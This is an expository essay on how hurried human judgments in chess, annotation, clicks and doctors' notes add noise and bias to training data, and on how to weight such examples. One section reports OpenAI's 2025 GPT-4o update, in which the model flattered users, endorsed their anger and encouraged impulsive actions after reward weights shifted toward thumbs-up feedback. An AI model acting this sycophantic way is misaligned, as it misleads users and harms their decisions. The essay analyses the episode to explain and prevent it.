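The time players had left on the clock provides some evidence about hurry. Among moves that took equally long in similarly difficult positions, players did better when they had more time left. Each extra minute raised the chance of finding the best move by 0.08 points in classical games, 0.6 points in rapid and 2.2 points in blitz, although the blitz figure is less certain.

This effect is easy to miss. In the 2022 version, players with more time left at first seemed to play slightly worse. The relationship reversed only when the researchers also accounted for how long each move took and how hard the position was. The first result probably arose because players with plenty of time spend it on hard positions, where they often make mistakes.

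Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, had already found that players did worse with less time left but better on moves they chose to play quickly. They used a different benchmark, an engine restricted to roughly human strength, but their games came from the same website and years as the 2022 version's, so this is not independent confirmation.

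### When the clock sets the pace

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) studied blitz chess tournaments, where players had five minutes for a whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Their blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings, which mostly reflect slower games. Burns concluded that differences in skill depend largely on fast processes, such as recognizing familiar patterns, rather than on slow calculation.

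This is good evidence that strong players are still stronger than weak ones when everybody has to hurry, but not that they play as well as usual. If the time limit made every player much worse by the same amount, their order would not change, and blitz results would still predict ratings perfectly.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, also questioned Burns's conclusion. They found that a difference in skill predicts the result of a game less well as the time limit gets tighter. This suggests that strong players' play suffers at least as much as weak players' when they cannot calculate. According to the news site Silicon Canals, a study of about 200 million online moves similarly found that extra time improved play, and that masters sometimes gained more from it than less experienced players did.

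Researchers have sometimes drawn opposite conclusions from the same numbers. When world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, he performed at a rating of 2646, compared with his usual 2750. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon saw this small drop as evidence that experts rely on recognition. Van Harreveld and colleagues replied that a drop that size would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to around 60th.

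Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, avoided the problem with rankings by grading the moves themselves. They studied 20 grandmasters who played both a normal tournament, with about three minutes a move, and a blitz tournament, with 7.5 seconds a move, in Wijk aan Zee. They kept 104 pairs of games in which the same two players met under both time limits, and counted a move as a blunder if the engine found a better one.

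Blunders rose from 20% of moves in the normal games to 27% in blitz, and their average size rose from about one pawn to one and a half. Together, these changes nearly doubled the average loss per move, from 0.20 pawns to 0.38. The players were among the best in the world, and 18 of the 20 showed this speed–accuracy trade-off, playing worse in blitz.

In a second study, Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship matches, in which players had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. Moves that took less than a minute were generally better than slower ones, as Sunde and colleagues also found. But in moves 36 to 40, just before the time limit, the fast moves were worse. Fast moves were also worse when players had five minutes or less left than when they had more. The same players' fast moves could therefore differ greatly in quality, depending on whether they had chosen to move fast.

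Moves made in under a minute included the fewest blunders, but those blunders tended to be large, losing more than the value of a pawn, whereas slow moves included more blunders of a smaller size. Counting only how often players found the best move may therefore make fast moves look safer than they are. This does not overturn the finding by Sunde and colleagues that faster moves were better, because they also measured quality by how much each move lost.

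Another weakness of chess times as evidence is that players can think while their opponent's clock is running. A move played in three seconds may result from several minutes of thought if the player correctly guessed the opponent's move.

### When to trust an expert's first idea

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to explain their disagreement and found that they agreed on most points.

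Klein's best-known subjects were fire commanders. He and his colleagues expected them to compare two possible plans, but they usually considered only one. The commander recognized the type of situation, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If the plan had a flaw, the commander adjusted it, and moved on to another only if the adjustment failed. Other researchers interviewed nurses in a newborn unit who could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, although at first they could not explain how.

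Kahneman had a different experience in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that quick expert judgment deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert has had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman's interviews showed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the judgment is sound.

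Chess meets both conditions, because its rules never change and a strong opponent soon punishes a bad move. Annotation often lacks the second, prompt feedback on mistakes. Someone who compares chatbot answers all day gets plenty of practice, but if nobody points out the false claims they approved, they may become faster without becoming more accurate. A steady, rapid pace is therefore weak evidence of expertise unless the annotator also has a record of accurate judgments.

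In Johnson and Raab's *Take The First* (2003), handball players watched scenes from a game and named the first action that came to mind for the player with the ball. They then listed other options and made a final choice. The first option was often the best. Buszard (2013), in *Examining the influence of acute instructional approaches*, reports that about 60% of participants kept their first option as their final decision. Johnson and Raab's explanation is that experienced players think of good options first, so a longer list mainly adds worse ones.

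*When to blink and when to think*, a follow-up with 54 players, found that those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But experts were also more intuitive than less skilled players. A preference for intuition may therefore partly result from skill, in which case telling a beginner to trust their instincts would not help.

First ideas are less reliable when the problem is hard. Vidulich and Tsang describe an experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues in which chess players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position. Both stronger and weaker players settled on better moves than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. If these players had been under a severe time limit, a dataset of their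 moves would have included many first ideas that they would have rejected with more time.

### What the simple model leaves out

The simple model assumes that the thresholds stay fixed while a person thinks. In practice, people may settle for less evidence as time passes. This can be sensible, because if neither option looks clearly better after a long time, the two are probably close in quality and further thought is unlikely to be worth the effort. Sunde and colleagues explain their results with a version of the model in which players do not know beforehand how much the moves differ in quality.

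According to Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed that accuracy then rises and falls with the threshold. If the threshold falls over time, later answers are less accurate, even on the same question. For example, if v is 1 and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.5, answers given at the start are right 88% of the time and those given at the end 73%. An answer can therefore be hurried even if it took a long time. An annotator who struggles with a comparison for 59 seconds and guesses just before a one-minute limit produces a poor label, which a filter that removed only fast answers would keep.

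In the simple model, right and wrong choices between the same two options take equally long on average. But in some experiments with difficult tasks, errors are faster. Researchers account for this by letting the total start at a random point between the thresholds instead of at zero. If it starts close to the wrong threshold, a little noise is enough to produce a quick mistake. When errors arise this way, a fast answer is more likely to be wrong than a slow one, even if the person has no deadline and the question is no easier than usual.

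The basic model also covers only two options, while the professionals in the 2022 chess study had about 30 legal moves in a typical position. Related models, in which several options race toward a threshold, can handle more than two.

Reading time is probably the biggest practical problem in interpreting response times for written answers. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) divides response time into time spent taking in the question and time spent deciding, and assumes that the first part is the same for every question a given person answers. This is reasonable for pictures of snacks but not for pairs of chatbot answers, which can range from a sentence to several pages. If an annotator reads for 60 seconds and decides in five, doubling the decision time lengthens the total by only 8%. An annotator who skims half of a long text will still look slower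 than one who reads a short text carefully, so response times are hard to compare without at least adjusting for length.

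## Do models inherit the faults of hurried choices?

If haste shifts people's choices in one direction, a model trained on those choices should learn the shift. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by giving hurried and unhurried people the same movie recommendation task, training separate models on each group's choices, and comparing the models. The models trained on hurried choices gave a bigger advantage to movies recommended by someone of the user's own race or gender. But the people themselves showed more bias when hurried in only one of the two experiments, so haste may not account for the whole difference between the models.

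### A formula for biased clicks

Agan and colleagues start from the finding that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. They write the probability that a person clicks on a post as

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

where u is how much the person would value the post, and g is 1 if its creator belongs to an out-group (a group the person is not part of) and 0 otherwise. The strength of the bias is b, which they assume is larger when people choose quickly.

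For a post with u = 1, the chance of a click is 73% if the creator belongs to the person's own group. For an out-group creator, the chance is 69% with a small bias (b = 0.2) and 62% with a larger one (b = 0.5). The person values all of these posts equally, but an algorithm that uses only clicks will rank out-group posts lower, and lower still if people clicked in a hurry. Agan and colleagues treat slow choices as the better guide to what people want, though they accept that nobody can observe a person's true preferences.

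The formula is flawed because the bias multiplies u, which reduces clicks only on posts that the person is more likely than not to click. If u is −1.5, the person has an 18% chance of clicking on an own-group post but, with a bias of 0.5, a 32% chance of clicking on an out-group post. People click on far fewer than half of the things they see, so the formula is better read as a statement of the prediction than as a description of behavior. Subtracting a fixed penalty from u would avoid the problem.

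### The movie experiment

In the first experiment, 981 people in the United States chose four movies from a list of 42 and received a link to watch one of them. The screen showed three movies at a time, each with a real user's review and a recommender's name, such as "Amanda A.," that signaled race and gender. Agan and colleagues assigned the names to the reviews at random, so differences between the movies could not explain any preference for particular names. They counted a recommender as own-group if the name matched the participant's race or gender.

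Half of the participants had five minutes and a warning that this was not much time, while a clock counted down in milliseconds. The other half had 15 minutes, a message that this was plenty, and a slower clock. Rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.7. Both groups looked at about 26 movies, so they spent roughly 9 and 13 seconds on each. Most of the pressure seems to have come from the warning and the clock rather than the five-minute limit, because the average rushed participant finished with more than a minute left.

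Without time pressure, participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if someone from their own group recommended it, a difference that could be due to chance. Under time pressure, the difference was 3.1 points. For comparison, they chose about 18% of the movies they saw recommended by someone outside their group.

One figure being significant and the other not does not show that haste made a difference, so the gap between the two conditions needs a test of its own. Agan and colleagues did run one. It put the gap at 2.1 points, with a margin of error from just above zero to about four. (The same analysis gives the unrushed preference as 0.9 points instead of 1.4.)

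Agan and colleagues suggest that rushed participants used the names without meaning to. Roberts and colleagues' explanation for framing effects would also fit. A name is much quicker to read than a review, so people in a hurry may have relied on the name because they had read little else. One rushed participant complained that the timer was too fast for them to read any of the recommendations.

The second experiment used 753 white men, which was meant to make the groups easier to define. Participants showed no clear own-group preference in either condition. The estimates were 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 with it, a small gap in the opposite direction from the one expected. These estimates were imprecise because any white or male name counted as own-group. That left only women with Black or Hispanic names in the out-group, and they recommended only about 15% of the movies that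 participants saw. The result is still compatible with haste increasing the preference by up to about two points. The average gap across the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, is about 1.1 points, with a margin of error from −0.4 to 2.6, so the participants' choices do not establish that haste increased the bias.

Agan and colleagues next trained one random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the choices of 70% of the rushed participants, and another on the choices of 70% of the unrushed participants. Each forest used ten inputs, including the movie's rating, whether it was in the user's favorite genre, and the race and gender of the user and the recommender. Both forests ranked movies for the same remaining participants, so differences between the rankings could not be due to differences between users.

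The table shows the own-group advantage according to their regressions, in percentage points for choices and in places on the list for rankings.

| | Unrushed | Rushed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Experiment 1, model's ranking | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Experiment 2, people's choices | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Experiment 2, model's ranking | 1.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

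Every gap is statistically significant except the one in participants' choices in the second experiment. Rushed participants there were no more biased than the others, but the model trained on their choices was more biased.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

A ranking can turn a tiny difference in clicks into a large difference in position. Suppose users click on 19% of own-group movies and 18% of out-group movies, and the model predicts clicks from group alone. If 28 of the 42 movies are own-group, sorting by predicted clicks puts all 28 at the top. The average own-group movie then ranks 21 places above the average out-group movie, although their click rates differ by only one percentage point.

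In this extreme case, haste would not change the ranking, because a gap of three points would produce the same order as a gap of one. Haste matters when the model also receives other information, such as genre. A stronger own-group preference can then outweigh a worse match with the user's tastes and move more own-group movies up the ranking.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) directly measured how much a model enlarged a bias in human judgements. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers then classified 65% of new groups as sad.

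The network did this because the answers were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, so for many groups of faces the network had little information except that "sad" was the more common answer. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3% bias added, and it showed a 3% bias. When they added the same bias to random labels, the network called every group sad.

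So noise and bias can be worse together than either is alone. Haste reliably makes some kinds of choice noisier, as the experiments on risk showed, so a model could become more biased when it learns from hurried people even if each person's bias stayed the same. This may have happened in the second movie experiment if rushed participants paid less consistent attention to genre and quality, which would have made the recommender's name a larger share of what the forest could predict. But Glickman and Sharot did not vary how long people saw the faces, so their experiment does not test this directly.

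Whether a model enlarges a bias depends on how developers use it. A predicted 53% probability of "sad" accurately reflects the data, and the bias grows only when somebody converts that probability into a single label or a ranking. Language models may enlarge biases in a similar way when they favor their most likely answers. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), studies typically find stronger biases in these models than in the people who produced the training data.

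But chance differences grow in the same way, which is a problem for the second movie experiment. The forest would have ranked own-group movies higher even if its training participants had picked slightly more of them by luck. The significance tests compare the rankings of two forests, one per condition, and do not account for how the forests would have differed with another sample of participants. Agan and colleagues could estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly shuffling participants between conditions at random, retraining the forests, and counting how often a gap of 1.4 places appeared.

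They argue instead that averaging makes a real bias easier to detect, and support this with a simulation. For samples of 50 clicks, the average p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no bias) was 0.42 in the raw clicks and 0.09 in a model's predictions. But the simulated model was a linear regression that included group membership, so its average prediction for each group exactly equals that group's average in the data. The predictions therefore contain the same gap as the clicks but with most of the scatter removed, which makes the gap look more certain than it is. With the simulation's settings, the test on predictions would find a significant difference roughly 70% of the time even if the two groups' true click rates were identical.

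A larger experiment could settle whether haste increased the bias in people's choices. Agan (2025), a registry entry also titled *Automating Automaticity*, describes two such experiments, each with 1,600 white men. The rushed group has five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how fast people must go before they feel stressed. The entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results. Each experiment can reliably detect a gap of 2.1 points, the size of the original finding, but could easily miss a gap half as large.

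A biased model can influence people's later choices, and a new model trained on those choices would be trained partly on the old model's bias. In a third movie experiment, 757 white men chose under time pressure from a list that was either in random order or ranked by the forest trained on the rushed choices from the second experiment. Their own-group preference was about 3.5 points stronger with the ranked list, probably because people start at the top and few reach the bottom. The instructions also told participants with the ranked list, but not the others, that the movies they would like most came first. Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with faces. After seeing the biased network's answers, people called 56% of the groups of faces sad, up from 50%.

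### Facebook's two rankings

Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory by comparing two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts, which people react to quickly and often. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose less often and more carefully. In a survey, 300 users described their friend decisions as more deliberate, by about 0.2 standard deviations on a combined scale. If hurried behavior makes algorithms more biased, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

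In 2020, 662 American users shared their screens with a research assistant and rated how much they wanted to see each of the first 60 posts in their News Feed. The assistant recorded each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by people of the user's own race appeared 1.2 places higher, about as much as a post gained when the user's rating rose by 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers found no such advantage in the friend suggestions of 436 of these users, and their margin of error rules out one larger than 0.2 places.

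They repeated the audit with about 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Own-group posts ranked 1.1 places higher in News Feed, while the difference in friend suggestions was close to zero but less certain. In both countries, users' own ratings showed little or no preference for posts from their own group. Users may have hidden such a preference, but they did not know the study was about race or religion, and none of the 50 the researchers asked guessed it.

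The audits show that News Feed favored own-group posts beyond what users said they wanted. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the audits cannot show that hurried clicks were the reason, because News Feed and the friend-suggestion algorithm differ in many other ways and Facebook does not disclose how they work. News Feed ranks posts from existing friends, while the other algorithm suggests people the user has not yet added. Users also rated how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. News Feed might also favor close friends, who are more often of the same race. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded family members, but closeness to other friends could still explain it.

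Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, offer an explanation that does not depend on haste. A platform learns about a post only when somebody reacts to it, and people react to some kinds of post more often than others, even when they value them equally. If users respond more often to posts from their own group, the algorithm collects information about those posts faster. Dai and colleagues prove that this alone can change how often an algorithm shows a post, even if the algorithm is designed to optimize only for what users value. Among algorithms that all learn to choose well in the long run, some show a post more often when its reaction rate rises, some less often, and some about as often as before.

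Comparing users' behavior with their wishes does not isolate haste either. Agan and colleagues report that own-group posts made up 45% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten in their feeds and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to. The last figure may reflect whose posts users see rather than a bias that grows at each step, because own-group posts also made up 60% of all the posts by people that the assistants recorded.

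Agan and colleagues propose two ways to correct an algorithm that has learned from hurried behavior. In one, a platform could ask a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts, train a model to predict where clicks differ from those answers, and adjust the ranking accordingly. The platform would not need to know in advance which groups were affected.

Alternatively, a platform could estimate what users prefer on reflection by comparing a more automatic behavior, such as liking, with a less automatic one, such as commenting. Suppose users favored their own group by six points in likes and four in comments, and the bias from acting automatically was twice as strong in likes. That bias would then be four points in likes and two in comments, leaving a two-point preference that users hold on reflection. This assumes that likes and comments differ only in how automatic they are,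 which is doubtful, since people also comment on posts to disagree with them.

### Notes by tired doctors

Fatigue can show in writing as well as in choices. Chao-Chun Hsu, Ziad Obermeyer and Chenhao Tan trained a model on more than 129,000 notes by emergency doctors to recognize which were written by doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days. According to the University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor's Notes Reveal When They're Tired?*, the signs the model picked up were more predictable words, less frequent use of "I think" or "I believe", and sometimes more tense or angry language.

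The model's fatigue score was also higher for notes from overnight shifts and from periods with many patients. An increase in the score was associated with a 19% drop in the share of tests for heart attacks that found one, though the university's account does not give the size of the increase. If the score does measure fatigue, tired doctors were worse at choosing which patients to test.

The link is only a correlation. On a busy night, doctors may write formulaic notes because they have no time, and they may also see patients whose symptoms are harder to interpret. The score could reflect haste or the mix of patients as much as fatigue. The study of Swedish nurses, which avoided this problem, found almost no effect. But those nurses differed in how many hours they had worked that day, while the doctors differed in how many days they had worked that week, so both results can be right.

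When the researchers applied the same model to notes written by language models, the fatigue score was 74% higher than for doctors' own notes. Predictable wording raises the score, and language models work by predicting likely words, so one trained only on the notes of well-rested doctors might score just as high. The result therefore doesn't show that language models have learned to write like exhausted doctors. To test for inheritance, researchers would have to train one model on notes by tired doctors and another on notes by rested ones, then compare the notes the models write.

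Filtering training data with such a score would remove machine-written notes along with those by tired doctors, and it might also remove notes by rested doctors who write in a plain, standard style. No one can tell from the wording alone whether the care described in a note was good.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one of several changes in the update was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

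ChatGPT's training combines several such signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it, and their weights affect what the model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.74. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70, although the individual scores haven't changed. OpenAI believes that something like this happened when the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

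Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up data, the same kind of data that had helped cause the problem.

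Neither of OpenAI's accounts directly supports treating the episode as a case of a model learning from hasty judgments, although clicking a thumbs-up usually takes little effort. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback", but it contrasts this with how users' interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. Short-term feedback need not be hurried. A person could study an answer for ten minutes, approve of it sincerely, and discover a month later that the advice was bad. OpenAI also published nothing about how long users took to click, and because it changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

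People may also like flattery when they have plenty of time. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. The answers also made people trust and prefer the AI more. If people still prefer such an AI after reflection, slower ratings would not have prevented the problem.

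## How much should a hurried example count?

Hurried examples can pass their noise and bias on to a model, but they are often much cheaper and more plentiful than considered ones, so discarding them all may make the model worse. How much they should count depends mainly on how far haste shifts people's answers in one direction. In the simplest case, a short formula gives the best weight.

### The best weight in the simplest case

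Suppose a company wants to know what share of people would prefer the first of two answers after careful thought. It has a small set of considered choices and a large set of hurried ones. The share in the considered set is right on average but varies by chance, with variance A (its average squared error). The share in the hurried set has a smaller variance, B, but haste biases it by δ.

If the company gives the hurried share a weight of w and the considered share a weight of 1 − w, and the chance errors are independent, the expected squared error is

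(1 − w)²·A + w²·(B + δ²)

As w grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest total:

w = A / (A + B + δ²)

*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) derives this formula for companies that want to reuse old experiments, which are biased because they tested slightly different changes.

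Suppose there are 100 considered choices and 10,000 hurried ones. If opinion is about evenly split, the variance of a share is 0.25 divided by the number of choices, so A is 0.0025 and B is 0.000025. With the considered choices alone, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 5 percentage points. The table shows what the hurried choices add, and its last column gives the number of extra considered choices that would improve the estimate by the same amount.

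| Bias from haste | Best weight on hurried share | Typical error at that weight | Typical error if all choices count equally | Hurried set is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 10,000 considered choices |
| 1 point | 95% | 1.1 points | 1.1 points | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 50% | 3.5 points | 5.0 points | 99 |
| 20 points | 6% | 4.9 points | 19.8 points | 6 |

Noise alone is rarely a good reason to discard data. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the company knows the variances and the bias, giving the hurried data the best weight always reduces the expected error, although the gain is tiny when the bias is large. Random clicks need a correction because they pull the share toward 50%. In the earlier example, where 30% random clicks made a 70% preference look like 64%, a company that knows the click rate can subtract 15 points from the 64% and divide by 0.7 to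 recover 70%. The correction roughly doubles B, but the hurried share should still get a weight of about 98%.

A shared bias is a bigger problem because it does not shrink as the data grow. With a bias of 5 points, a million more hurried choices would leave the typical error at about 3.5 points, while 900 more considered choices would cut it to 1.5. At that level of bias, the hurried choices are never worth more than 100 considered ones in total, however many the company collects.

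The right discount for haste also depends on how many hurried choices there are and how biased they are. In this example, each hurried choice should count 1/(1 + 4nδ²) times as much as a considered one, where n is the number of hurried choices and δ is their bias. With a bias of 5 points (δ = 0.05), a hurried choice should count half as much as a considered one if there are 100 hurried choices, but only about a hundredth as much if there are 10,000.

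The bias also depends on the model's purpose. Moves made with ample time are biased examples for a chess model meant to predict moves in time trouble, but if the model is meant to play well, only moves that players had to rush should count for less.

### Estimating the bias

To use the formula, a builder needs a rough estimate of δ. Estimating it requires hurried and considered judgments of the same cases, or at least of cases divided at random between the two conditions. If annotators rushed through medical questions and took their time over cooking questions, a difference between the two sets of judgments could come from the haste or from the subject.

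The estimate is also imprecise. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) notes that if the two estimates are independent, the gap between them has a variance of A + B. The bias is then at least as hard to estimate as the share itself. In the example, the gap has a typical error of 5 points, so a true bias of 5 points could easily look like 0 or 10.

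For a single quantity like this share, no method can beat the considered data alone at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues tested a simple method that estimates the bias from the gap and puts the result into the formula. It helps when the bias is small and does some harm when the bias is moderate. When the bias is very large, the gap is obvious, so the method gives the biased data almost no weight. Zhang and colleagues propose a more cautious method that uses the biased data only if a statistical test indicates the bias is low.

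Asking the same people the same questions twice gives a more precise estimate, because differences between people and between questions cancel out. If only 10 people in 100 change their answer, the typical error of the gap falls from 5 points to about 3. A builder can also measure the bias on a few hundred questions and assume that it is similar on thousands of others. If the bias always has the same direction and size, subtracting it is better than reducing the weight of hurried examples. For example, if haste always adds 5 points to the longer answer's share, the builder can subtract 5 points and use all the data. Reducing the weight makes more sense when the builder knows how large the bias usually is but not its direction in a given case.

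A reward model scores many answers at once, which makes the problem somewhat easier. When three or more quantities are being estimated, methods like those in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) can lower the total error without knowing the bias in advance. But Zhang and colleagues note that such methods do not guarantee a smaller error for any particular quantity.

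### Weights in training

To apply weights in training, a builder multiplies the penalty for each example by its weight and divides by the sum of the weights:

L = Σwᵢℓᵢ / Σwᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the penalty on example i, such as the behavioral cloning loss, and wᵢ is its weight. In the earlier example, players found the right move 90% of the time when they had ample time and 60% of the time in time trouble, and a model trained with equal weights gave that move a probability of 75%. If the hurried records have a weight of 0.25, the probability rises to 84%.

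Unequal weights leave more room for chance errors, since a few examples have most of the influence. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

If 100 considered choices each have a weight of 1 and 10,000 hurried choices each have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is 396, so the weighted average has as much chance error as an average of 396 equally weighted choices. But this measure ignores bias. If the hurried choices have a bias of 5 points, the weighted average is only about as accurate as an average of 199 considered choices.

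Builders also have to decide whether to weight whole examples or parts of them. A chess player may make 35 careful moves and then rush the last five, so one weight for the whole game would be wrong for some of the moves. Roboticists have a similar problem with demonstrations that are good in some parts and poor in others. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) gives each subtask within a demonstration its own weight. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) weights short stretches of action, because a successful run can still contain poor actions.

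*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) also weights short stretches, using a second model that predicts how far each one advanced the task. A stretch with average progress gets a weight of 0.5. The weight rises to 1 at two standard deviations above average and falls to 0 at two below.

### Learning the weights from the data

Few datasets record who had to hurry, so a builder may have to learn how much weight to give each example, usually by estimating how good each example or person is.

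Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, used confidence scores, which estimate the probability that an action came from an expert. Only 20% of the actions had scores, and a classifier predicted the rest. Each action's weight was its score divided by the average score. If a third of the actions came from experts, the average score would be one third, and an action with a score of 0.9 would have a weight of 2.7.

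In simulated robot tasks, this method worked much better than treating all the demonstrations as equally good, and it tolerated random errors in the scores. However, a computer model generated the scores instead of people, and Wu and colleagues did not test errors that all the scorers shared. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) instead adjusts the weights according to how well the resulting model performs.

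Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, needed no scores, only a record of who gave each demonstration. For a choice among K actions, they write the probability that a person takes action a in situation s as

P(a) = ρ·π(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/K

where π is the ideal behavior and ρ is the person's expertise. Someone with an expertise of 1 follows π, and someone with an expertise of 0 picks at random. Training estimates both at once, and an action from a less expert person affects π less because it is more likely to be a guess. Suppose there are four possible actions and the model currently gives the observed one a probability of 25%. The action then has 90% of its normal influence if the person's expertise is 0.9, and 10% if it is 0.1. On chess endgames, the method ranked five groups of players in the correct order of skill, although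 its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to language models. A mid-sized model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4% on Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. The gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset, because the researchers used only the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers. The method made almost no difference with trained raters of similar quality.

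These methods are poorly suited to handling haste. *REALM* gives each person one fixed level of expertise, but the same person may be careful in the morning and rushed in the afternoon. A builder with timing data could treat a person's rushed and unrushed work as work by two different people. If everyone is equally rushed, though, there are no reliable people for the method to identify. It also estimates expertise poorly when there are only two options, as in most preference data. On one such dataset, its estimates of expertise for annotators who were right 90% of the time ranged from 0.28 to 0.44.

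The formula also assumes that mistakes are random. When Ghiasvand and colleagues made each simulated annotator err in a consistent way, the average gain for the mid-sized model fell from 10.5 points to 5.1. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns of a worse outcome, in which learned weights drift toward poor demonstrations because they are the majority.

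*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for mistakes that follow a pattern. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two kinds of behavior, one good and one poor, in different proportions. The method can separate the two kinds but may mislabel them, so an expert checks five actions and the method swaps the labels if necessary. Checking only one action worked about as well.

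The method separated the two almost perfectly when between 10% and 90% of each demonstrator's actions were good. When only 5% to 15% of every demonstrator's actions were good, just 43% to 79% of the actions it first marked as good really were, although further training in the simulator raised this to at least 88%. The demonstrators were computer programs, and hurried people may have more than two patterns of behavior. Still, the need for an expert's check suggests that a method needs a few trusted judgments even when it learns the weights by itself.

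Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid explicit weights. They assume that people aim for a result they find acceptable, and that this standard may slip as they tire. They train the model to beat each demonstration on every measure of cost, such as how far a spacecraft lands from its target and how much it spins. Once the model clearly beats a sloppy demonstration, that demonstration stops affecting training. The method requires measurable costs, which are hard to define for something like essay quality.

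### Situations that occur only under pressure

Some situations force people to hurry. A driver who brakes for a child running into the road has no time to think, so every record of this situation is hurried. A filter that removes hurried decisions would remove all of these records, and a model trained on the rest would have to learn to handle the emergency from examples of calm driving.

Reducing the weight can have nearly the same effect. If emergencies make up 1% of the data and have a weight of 0.01, they contribute only about a ten-thousandth of the total weight, so the model can handle them badly with little effect on its training loss. Reducing the weight also doesn't correct the drivers' mistakes, because the most common action in a situation is still the most common when every example of that situation has the same low weight.

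Methods that learn the weights have similar trouble with gaps in the data. The theory behind Beliaev and colleagues' method assumes that every demonstrator sometimes encounters every situation. Pan and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the model stays within situations the demonstrations cover.

Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, describe a related problem with scoring demonstrations by their results. A car that starts far from its destination gets a lower score than one that starts next to it, even if both drive perfectly. Selecting by score would therefore remove the difficult starts. They take the starting point into account when scoring. Similarly, a builder could compare emergency responses only with one another and give the most weight to the best ones.

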